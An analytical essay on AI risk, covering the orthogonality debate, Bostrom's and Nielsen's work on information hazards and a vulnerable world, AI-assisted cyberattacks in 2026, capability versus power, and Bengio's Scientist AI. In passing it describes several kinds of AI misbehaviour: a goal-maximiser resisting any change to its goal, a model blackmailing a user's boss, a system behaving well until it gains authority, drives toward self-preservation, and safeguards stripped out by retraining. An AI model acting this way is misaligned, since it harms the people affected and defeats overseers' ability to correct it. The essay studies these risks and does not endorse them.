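Müller and Cannon offer their opponents four possible replies: the machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the revision. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, rejects the first because a superintelligence can think about anything people can. He rejects the last because a machine's goal is whatever its actions aim at. He considers it an open question how often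 such a machine would reflect on its final goal.

He defends the remaining option, that the machine would rarely revise its goal. Until it changes its goal, the machine can judge a new one only by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each goal would produce, and making paperclips will nearly always produce more. The exceptions resemble the bargain with Alice. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser switched to protecting ecosystems, and offered 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did, the maximiser would switch because doing so would result in more paperclips.

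Häggström says the Go player can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, but will not conclude that the thought is true. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, and intelligence helps a thinker avoid false beliefs. He sees no need for two kinds of intelligence, because every example of reasoning in the dispute serves some goal.

Häggström has the stronger argument about ambiguity. A machine could escape human control through instrumental intelligence alone, since escaping only requires it to achieve its aims, so "intelligence" can have that meaning in both premises. His account of reflection is weaker, because it assumes that the machine starts with a definite final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow outlook, he answered that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip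 maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But any change of goal can be redescribed in this way afterwards, so no behaviour could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström concedes some circularity here. He also doubts whether people have final goals at all, and if intelligent humans can do without them, some intelligent machines might too.

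### Would a very intelligent machine see what is good?

The Go player's reasoning would look different if "bad" had a meaning that did not depend on anyone's goals. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If it is correct, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and give up its goal of making paperclips. This idea is close to Socrates' belief that nobody does wrong knowingly.

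Häggström points out that realism alone would not be enough. Three things would have to be true together:

- Objective moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- Any such agent that knows them is bound to act on them.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A Go-playing machine could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, without changing its goal, which concerns only Go. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If each independently had an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be one in eight.

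Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the right thing to do is maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and gave up the other galaxies.

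Nobody has shown that the three conditions cannot all hold, so the objection lowers the estimated risk. But a designer who relied on it would be risking a great deal on an unresolved philosophical dispute. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, and in 2021 he estimated a roughly 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years.

### Intelligence that comes with values

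Heylighen rejects orthogonality without relying on objective morality. He argues that intelligence and values develop together, in both living things and language models. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous, so the taste is both a prediction and a judgement. Evolution added many such filters, which pick out what matters to the animal's survival. The animal therefore does not build a neutral picture of the world first and then decide what it wants.

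He thinks that any intelligence needs filters like these, because there are too many possibilities to examine one by one. With about 30 legal moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player faces some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions. He argues that a machine that judged everything by its contribution to one fixed goal would be overwhelmed, and so could never become intelligent enough to threaten humanity.

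Language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen concludes that models absorb human values along with human knowledge. He sees zero chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

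The argument shows that an intelligent system needs filters to tell what is relevant, but those filters need not be benevolent. A con artist, for example, quickly notices which of his neighbours are lonely and have savings. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades by searching selectively in pursuit of one fixed goal. Heylighen would answer that rules of thumb for chess do not carry over to the open world. That is a fair reason to think a single-minded machine of great general ability would be hard to build, but it does not prove that nobody could build one.

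Heylighen's account of language models is more persuasive as a claim about what they usually do. People condemn murder in writing far more often than they recommend it, and a system trained to predict that writing will pick up the pattern. But the training text also includes propaganda and instructions for fraud. He warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for compromising information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He proposes extra training to prevent this, which would be unnecessary if the values in the text were enough. He also accepts that a developer who forced a model to maximise a single measure would risk the King Midas problem.

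### From possible goals to likely ones

Heylighen's evidence about language models does not contradict the weak orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about which combinations of capability and goals are possible, and he describes the goals that one way of building AI tends to produce. The strongest objection to using the thesis in arguments about risk is that it leaves open how often capable systems will have bad goals.

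If a highly capable system could have any of 1,000 goals, and only ten were acceptable to people, training that picked a goal at random would produce a bad one 99% of the time. Training that strongly favoured the acceptable ten might produce a bad one only 1% of the time. The orthogonality thesis would be true in both cases. The number of bad goals is a reason to expect one only if training resembles a random draw, and developers choose the data and rewards so that it doesn't.

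Even a small chance of a bad goal can make the expected value of extra ability negative. In the earlier example, a bad goal did 100 times as much harm as a good one did good, so a 1% chance of a bad goal was just enough to do this.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that one might picture a system's goal as changing while the system learns and reflects, until it settles. The goal could settle almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but would always settle in the same place if all three conditions about morality hold. Between these extremes, there might be a handful of goals on which a system could settle. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a goal, but they would only need to start the system with one that would develop into the goal they wanted.

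Orthogonality therefore means that designers can't rely on greater intelligence alone to make a system good. It also gives them some hope, because if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so can a good one. How likely a system is to have bad goals depends on how training works, including how often it leads to goal misgeneralization.

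## The view that knowledge is dangerous whoever holds it

Suppose training works perfectly, and a system has all the knowledge it needs and the goal its developers intended, which is to do whatever its user asks. If a user asks for help killing a great many people, the system helps. People who think knowledge is dangerous whoever holds it see this kind of harm as the main problem with highly capable AI.

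In this argument, an obedient AI does what the user really wants, so it would help a murderer kill. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) also warns about obedient AI, but its examples are machines that carry out badly stated instructions to the letter. King Midas had that problem when his wish was granted literally and his food turned to gold, which he did not want.

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in detail that the basic danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, is the power it confers. He thinks it matters much less whether people or the machine itself wields that power. Two of Bostrom's earlier ideas help explain why.

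### When true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as a blueprint, or a general idea, since a capable expert who learns that something is possible can often work out the details.

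Drawing attention to published information can also be hazardous, which is relevant to the common objection that a chatbot only repeats what anyone could find in a library. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm must find a method that works among countless options. Suppose only three of 10,000 papers are useful, and each paper takes an hour to read. Reading them all would take about five working years, while someone who knew which three to read would need an afternoon. Nielsen adds that much of an outstanding scientist's work is combining published findings.

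Defenders can create these hazards themselves. A country that develops a new weapon also produces information that its enemies may steal or copy, so that in the next war, as Bostrom puts it, "we battle our own inventions". He suggests that a country with a large lead may sometimes be safer if it slows its research. If secrets leak faster as the lead grows, faster research may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Secrecy can also backfire, because trying to hide an idea suggests that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

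Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so his paper shows only that true information can do harm, not that it often does.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

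Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from common materials. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but he could persuade them only by explaining the danger, which would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, the students it expelled would try to guess why, and foreign scientists would make the discovery anyway. Confiscating the materials would mean giving up much of modern industry. Bostrom concludes that someone would destroy a city sooner or later.

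The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
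- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

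The easier a weapon is to use, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. A bomb that destroys one city threatens civilisation only if hundreds of people can make and use it, but one competent group would be enough if a single release could kill billions.

This means that reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction helps surprisingly little. Suppose a new technology would let one person kill somewhere between a million and eight billion people, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. The range covers about 3.9 such steps. Halving the number of would-be killers prevents devastation only if the original number was enough to cause it and half that number is not. This is true only within a single doubling of the number each person could kill, or 0.3 of a tenfold step, so the chance that halving prevents devastation is about 0.3 ÷ 3.9, or 8%.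 Bostrom's estimate is 5% or 10%. In the formula for expected harm, halving the attempts would halve the harm. Bostrom gets a smaller effect because he asks whether the damage crosses a threshold, rather than how large it is on average.

Some of his other cases require no unusual malice. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, so that even cautious governments felt pressure to use it. A profitable activity might do a little damage each time but devastate civilisation if billions of people took it up. An obedient system would help with either, since its users would have ordinary motives.

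### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen assumes that someone has built a superintelligent system that can also act in the physical world. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Deep understanding of the world is *dual-use*: it serves helpful and harmful ends alike.
2. "Understand the world as deeply as possible" is a clear target for developers, but people disagree about which truths a system should withhold.
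3. Some developers will therefore build systems with few limits, and other people will remove the limits from existing systems, so unrestricted systems will spread.
4. Aligning any single system therefore does not remove the danger.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives quantum mechanics as an example of dual-use understanding. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the danger. He quotes at length from a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann made a similar point. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques were too closely entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs".

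But if understanding is dual-use, defenders gain it too. A biologist who knows how a disease spreads is better able to stop it. Nielsen answers that attack and defence need not be equally easy, and that people have found it very hard to defend against nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to assume that defence will always keep up, but it does not show that attackers usually gain more. Which side gains more probably varies from one technology to another.

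The claim about targets is weaker. A developer can check a system's predictions against the world, but someone has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Nielsen expects armed forces, many open-source developers and people who value truth for its own sake to draw the line in different places from today's consumer products. But people who disagree about difficult cases may agree about extreme ones. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help with mass murder, and laws with vague boundaries often work tolerably well. Despite this objection, Nielsen's argument can hold even if only a few developers reject limits, provided that their systems are capable enough and other people can obtain them.

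For that reason, the argument depends heavily on how far unrestricted systems spread. Nielsen cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues retrained an openly released model for a few hundred dollars so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology. Nielsen also notes that developers can reuse the techniques behind restricted models to build unrestricted ones.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a terrible crime, and 99 of the 100 available systems refuse. If each person tries one system at random, about ten get help. If they keep looking, all 1,000 do. The spread of a capability therefore matters a great deal, because making one more system refuse achieves little while an equally capable system that will help is still available.

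Developers can respond by keeping their strongest models private, or by trying to leave dangerous knowledge out of them. If freely available models are weaker than private ones, defenders also have some time to prepare. Nielsen replies that such barriers are unstable. He writes that anyone who can build one artificial mind of this kind can scale up to a million. That is a reason to doubt that restrictions will last forever, but even a few years' delay could matter a great deal if people used it to build defences.

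He concludes that the existence of superintelligence is the problem, whether or not individual systems are aligned. He does not deny that a machine might escape human control, but he objects that people who find this implausible then dismiss the whole risk. In his view, an obedient machine could be just as destructive in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

### Institutions and materials

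Nielsen considers the best objection to be that, even if unrestricted systems spread, people could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous biological material and use the police and intelligence services, with superintelligent systems to help them. Societies have usually dealt with new technologies this way, allowing innovation and responding to problems as they appear. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was a response to the hole in the ozone layer.

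A good deal of historical evidence supports this objection. Nielsen himself points out that violence between people has fallen over the past four centuries, even though science has given individuals much more power. He credits better cooperation, norms and institutions. He thinks that for each failure, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of other innovations. He expects the same approach to work well with AI in the short term.

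He worries that a sudden advance may not give institutions time to adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy's mistake shows that experts can fail to foresee a technology, but it does not show that institutions will fail to manage it. By Bostrom's account, only nine states had nuclear weapons 73 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody had used one in war since.

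This success owes much to scarce materials. Nielsen reports that a book about a leading weapons designer prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the material is hard to obtain. If so, the knowledge spread without causing disaster because people who had it still lacked the material.

By the mid-1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but fell far short of that aim. A sceptic can conclude that money, education and intent are not enough for destruction on that scale. Nielsen thinks instead that such groups have mostly lacked competence, and that a superintelligent system could supply it.

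Nielsen expects superintelligence to also remove many physical obstacles, for instance by using robots to gather data faster than people can. But he accepts that science depends on observations, some of which take a long time, and that new obstacles will replace the old ones. Bostrom likewise thinks material controls work well when a dangerous technology needs something rare, but not when it needs only things that are already widely available.

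Nobody knows whether such a technology exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the name *Friendly World Hypothesis* for the view that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything so destructive, which is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's idea. To show how a danger could go unsuspected, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until they understood the chemistry. Anyone who did understand it could set the whole surface alight, so the inhabitants' safety would depend mainly on their ignorance.

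The planet shows that a vulnerable world is possible, but it is not evidence that Earth is one. Nielsen thinks such evidence is hard to give, because if people can already describe a route to catastrophe, discovering it doesn't require superintelligence. He discussed the matter at length with an acquaintance who thought the vulnerable world hypothesis extremely unlikely, and neither could prove his case. His argument is therefore a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not to be very confident about how likely it is.

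That uncertainty matters because the strongest remedies are drastic. Bostrom thinks a general defence would require far more effective policing and global government. In one of his sketches, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send recordings to a computer that alerts officials to suspicious activity. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. Such a system would also give a government a great deal of dangerous knowledge about its citizens, which it could misuse.

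### Can alignment work add to the danger?

Nielsen argues that people who work on alignment may be making matters worse if the main danger is the power that superintelligence confers. He accepts that they reduce some risks, including the risk of losing control of a machine. But a controllable system is also easier to sell, so he argues that their work makes superintelligence more attractive to investors and brings it closer.

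He attributes this to market incentives. Customers will pay for an assistant that follows instructions, so companies have a reason to develop one. Few customers will pay to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Companies therefore supply too little of this kind of safety. Nielsen has suggested that governments might tax the dangers AI creates, much as they tax carbon emissions. He also favours *differential technological development*, Bostrom's proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks.

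The overall effect of alignment work depends on quantities that Nielsen does not estimate. Suppose it cuts the chance of catastrophe from an uncontrolled machine from 10% to 5%, but brings superintelligence forward by two years. If each lost year of preparation adds two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe through misuse, that risk rises by four points, which is less than the five-point reduction. If each lost year adds three points, the risk from misuse rises by six, and the work does more harm than good.

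The claim is also strongest when alignment means obedience to the user. But developers may want a system to refuse to help with mass murder, and making it refuse reliably is also alignment work. Such a system might warn its developers that a line of research was becoming dangerous. Nielsen would answer that someone else will build a system that doesn't refuse, but then his case again depends on how quickly such systems spread. A machine that escapes control could also do harm without a newly discovered weapon if people have already let it run their infrastructure. The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason to spend more on other kinds of safety, but a weak reason to stop working on alignment.

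### Cyberattacks in 2026

Computer security offers a partial test of these arguments. Knowledge of a software flaw is dual-use, because the same discovery lets a defender repair the flaw or an attacker exploit it. Attackers also don't face the natural barrier of needing rare materials. The test is only partial because a typical cyberattack does far less damage than the catastrophes Nielsen has in mind.

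On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software with either cheap open models or access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The software lets AI agents carry out an attack with little human help. These agents are faster and cheaper than people working without the software, and they search more thoroughly.

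Much of this is what one would expect from Nielsen's argument. There is no sign in the NCSC's account that the models had goals of their own, so the attacks look like misuse of obedient systems. The tools had also spread widely. Their designers meant them for *red teaming*, in which security experts attack a system to test its defences, but attackers used them against the people the tools were supposed to protect.

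But the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they could not already obtain. The agents were also "noisy", so they are easy to detect for now, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals much, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. In the formula for expected harm, that mainly means more attempts, and perhaps a higher chance that each succeeds.

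Thorough searching can greatly improve an attacker's chances even when every weakness is familiar. Suppose a company has 100 places where a mistake could let an attacker in, and has secured each with 99% reliability. An attacker who can check only five has about a 5% chance of finding a way in, while one who checks all 100 has a 63% chance. If the company searches first with the same tools and raises its reliability to 99.9%, the thorough attacker's chance falls to about 10%. The same knowledge can therefore help either side, depending on who acts on it first.

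Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. He noted that big technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), who reported these figures in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, added that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

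Exploitation could still rise without attackers becoming more skilful. For example, if they exploited 1% of known flaws, an increase from 10,000 known flaws to 20,000 would raise the number exploited from 100 to 200.

Finding a flaw does not remove it, either. Horne warned that attackers could now discover and exploit weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". After a supplier repairs a program, its users still have to install the update. Many of the weaknesses in the NCSC's report, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, are mistakes in how an organisation set up its own systems, so a supplier's update will not correct them.

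The evidence therefore suggests that attackers have the advantage for now, especially against organisations that have neglected basic security. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an attack fails, while a defensive program that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers can do serious harm.

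These figures don't show that the advantage must last. Defenders can search their own systems before an attack, and a single repair can protect millions of computers once people install it. Defenders often lack money and attention rather than knowledge. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to weaknesses that have existed for years. This supports both the view that institutions can cope and Nielsen's worry that they will act too late. The attacks in the November report came mostly from cheap, widely available tools, and stronger models may change the balance again. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for every organisation, including those that had kept up basic security.

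## The view that the danger lies in agency and authority

Some people locate the danger in agency and authority. They hold that knowledge harms no one until somebody or something acts on it with enough access to do damage, so they worry less about what a system knows or wants than about what people allow it to do. For them, a typical case is a forgotten access key that lets an attacker into a system whose owner never meant to let anyone in.

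The AI assistant from the first example of expected harm shows the appeal of this view. Its more capable version did $1 million of expected harm a year through five successful attempts. If all that harm passes through payments, capping the assistant's spending at $1,000 per request cuts the loss to $5,000 without changing what it knows or how inclined it is to do harm.

### Capability and power

The best-known recent case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can and should keep control of it.

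They separate capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Human biology has changed little since prehistory, yet people can now alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. A person can also be very capable and have almost no power, like a chess champion locked in a cell.

On this account, losing control of AI would take two steps. Growing capability would have to give AI systems great power, and those systems would then have to act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. Writers who fear superintelligence are usually pessimistic about doing that, so they try to prevent the second by giving the systems good goals.

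Many of their methods come from older fields. A circuit breaker halts a system when a measurement crosses a set limit, and regulators introduced new ones for share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010. Under the computer security rule of *least privilege*, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an assistant that books meetings can read a calendar but not a bank account. Wiener worried most about machines too fast for anyone to interrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor point to nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic systems handle whatever needs a fast response and people control the rest.

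Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend a system's authority in stages, as it proves reliable on less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This staged approach would catch a clumsy or over-literal system, but it would do much less against one that behaved well until it had the authority it needed. They regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect the internals of a system they suspect of it.

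Organisations don't always wait for proof that an AI tool works before they use it. The essay gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its warnings could come too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why careful fields adopt complex AI slowly, but hospitals were already using the tool before anyone found its main flaw.

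The two apply the same reasoning to misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, because that depends on what the sender does next. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters and web browsers. Against biological weapons, they would rely on screening people's orders for materials, a kind of barrier that Nielsen doubts will last.

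### Will people hand the power over?

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a person to approve every action tends not to last as a form of control. Usually the person starts approving actions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor wins the business.

The assistant's figures show how both could happen. At 30 seconds a request, a full-time reviewer gets through about 216,000 requests a year and sees only about two that would lead to a harmful attempt, which makes it hard to stay alert. Reviewing all million requests takes about 8,300 hours, which costs $200,000 at $24 an hour. The original assistant caused an expected loss of only $50,000, so its owner would save $150,000 a year by dropping the reviews, even if the reviews caught every harmful attempt and the owner paid for all the damage. The more capable version has an expected loss of $1 million, so the reviews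 are worth keeping if the owner has to pay for the damage. If strangers bear the loss, dropping the reviews still saves the owner $200,000.

Critics think that competitive pressures will decide how much authority AI systems get. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a Substack essay, names the profit motive and the AI race between the United States and China as forces that could speed up adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. If the critics are right, AI systems could gain power without seizing it, because each company or army would hand over a little more after a rival had done so. People do tend to give better models more freedom.

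Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races to cut corners on safety are old, and that regulation has ended them by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This happened with steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. Their modern example is driverless cars. In early 2025 Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led on safety. Cruise had been more aggressive and was about to close, partly because it had lost its licence, and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits but was still competing. Four companies are a small sample. The example also depends on a regulator with the power to take cars off the road, a power California used against Waymo itself in November 2026.

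In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators acted slowly, and researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms caused. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this case themselves, and expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may find it hardest to hold back when a rival does not.

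In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they keep their earlier argument and state its conditions more plainly. They write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a program that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial.

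But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is some sharp break with the past, for instance through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They want many kinds of defence, including alignment, and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience, which was also central to the 2025 essay, is a more modest aim than keeping power away from every capable system, because it matters most when somebody has failed to do that.

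### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers had reached a similar view before modern AI existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the reactor had received a dose of catalyst, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer followed its program and left the flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, even though every part, including the software, had worked.

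Leveson concludes that safety depends on control more than on reliable parts. Accidents happen when parts interact in unsafe ways because a *safety constraint* is missing or nothing enforces it. In the reactor, the missing constraint was that cooling must keep pace with the reaction, whatever else goes wrong. She sees enforcement as the work of a hierarchy in which the computer constrains the valves, operators constrain the computer, managers constrain the operators and regulators constrain the company. Each level needs accurate reports from the one below.

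She takes from Ashby the conditions for controlling any process: a goal, the ability to act, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. Her account therefore includes knowledge. A computer that understood the reaction might have prevented the accident. A simple device that opened the cooling valve whenever catalyst was added would also have prevented it, without any understanding of the reaction.

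In 1993, Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at JPL, reported on 387 software errors that engineers had found during the integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Few were coding slips inside a single part of a program. Among the potentially dangerous errors in which the software did the wrong thing or left something out, the engineers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement in 62% of cases on Voyager and 79% on Galileo. In the rest, they had understood the requirement but carried it out badly. Other potentially dangerous errors came largely from misunderstandings about how the software fitted together with the rest of the spacecraft.

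Late testing understates how common coding slips are, because programmers have removed most of them by then. Lutz's percentages also aren't direct evidence about authority. A misunderstood requirement is partly a lack of knowledge among the engineers, not in the machine, and partly a gap between what the designers needed and what they specified. Leveson's remedy is for engineers to limit the damage that any one part can do when it acts on a mistake, since nobody will find every misunderstanding in advance.

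### Tools and agents

A system that never acts would need fewer limits. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting this possibility. He distinguished *tool AI* from *agent AI*. Google Maps is a tool because it works out a good route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky imagined a far more advanced tool that could work out which action would best serve some purpose and explain the likely results. An agent would also carry out the action. He thought developers might well build tools first, because most software already works as a tool.

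Yudkowsky replied the same year that a planning tool still needs a standard for choosing which plans to show, and that its users might not foresee what a very clever plan would do. King Midas would be no better off if a machine gave him instructions for turning everything to gold and he followed them himself.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools are safer, they will lose to agents because agents are more useful. One reason is speed, since a trading program that waits for a person's approval will lose money to one that doesn't. Agents can also learn and think better because they can choose which examples to study, which calculations to spend time on and which experiments to run. For example, suppose a material fails at one of 1,024 possible loads. A system that receives test results in order of load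 needs about 512 of them on average to find the failure point, while a system that chooses each test based on the previous result needs ten.

Events so far have supported Branwen's argument. By early 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on agents that plan and act across many kinds of task, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. But his argument is mainly about what people will want to build, and laws or cautious customers can change that. A system can also recommend the most informative experiment without having permission to run it.

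### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is trying to develop a system that has extensive knowledge but no goals of its own. He and his colleagues call it *Scientist AI*. Its *world model* produces theories that could explain the data, and its *inference machine* uses them to answer questions, giving more weight to the more probable theories.

For example, an AI agent running a factory might propose mixing two chemicals. One theory, with a probability of 95%, implies that the mixture is harmless. Another, with a probability of 5%, implies that it explodes 40% of the time. The inference machine would put the chance of an explosion at 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would put it at zero. If the owners had set a limit of 1%, Scientist AI could act as a *guardrail* and block the agent. The owners judge that explosions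 are bad and that 1% is the most anyone should risk, so neither part of the machine has to prefer one outcome to another.

Bengio and colleagues trace the unintended goals of current systems to two features of their training. Models learn to imitate human writing, which often expresses drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers for their effect on the people who judge them. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both features.

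Scientist AI's training data would separate facts from claims, to keep the system from imitating the text it learns from. If a novel contains the line "I won't let you switch me off", an ordinary language model learns that the line is plausible text. Scientist AI would learn that a novelist wrote the line, and would have to explain why the novelist wrote it.

Training would also never reward Scientist AI for the results of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a panic that makes the bank fail, so a system rewarded whenever its published forecasts proved correct might learn to start panics. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed body of data, and its developers would not choose between versions based on the effects each version's answers had in the world. It would keep no memory between questions, which would make long schemes harder.

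More computing power should bring such a system closer to the single best answer its training aims at. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect it to become safer as it becomes more capable, and agents to become more dangerous.

In July 2026 they published a formal version of the argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if the chance that it causes some specified harm exceeds a set threshold even behind its guardrail. They prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces one:

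chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

Suppose untrained, randomly generated predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

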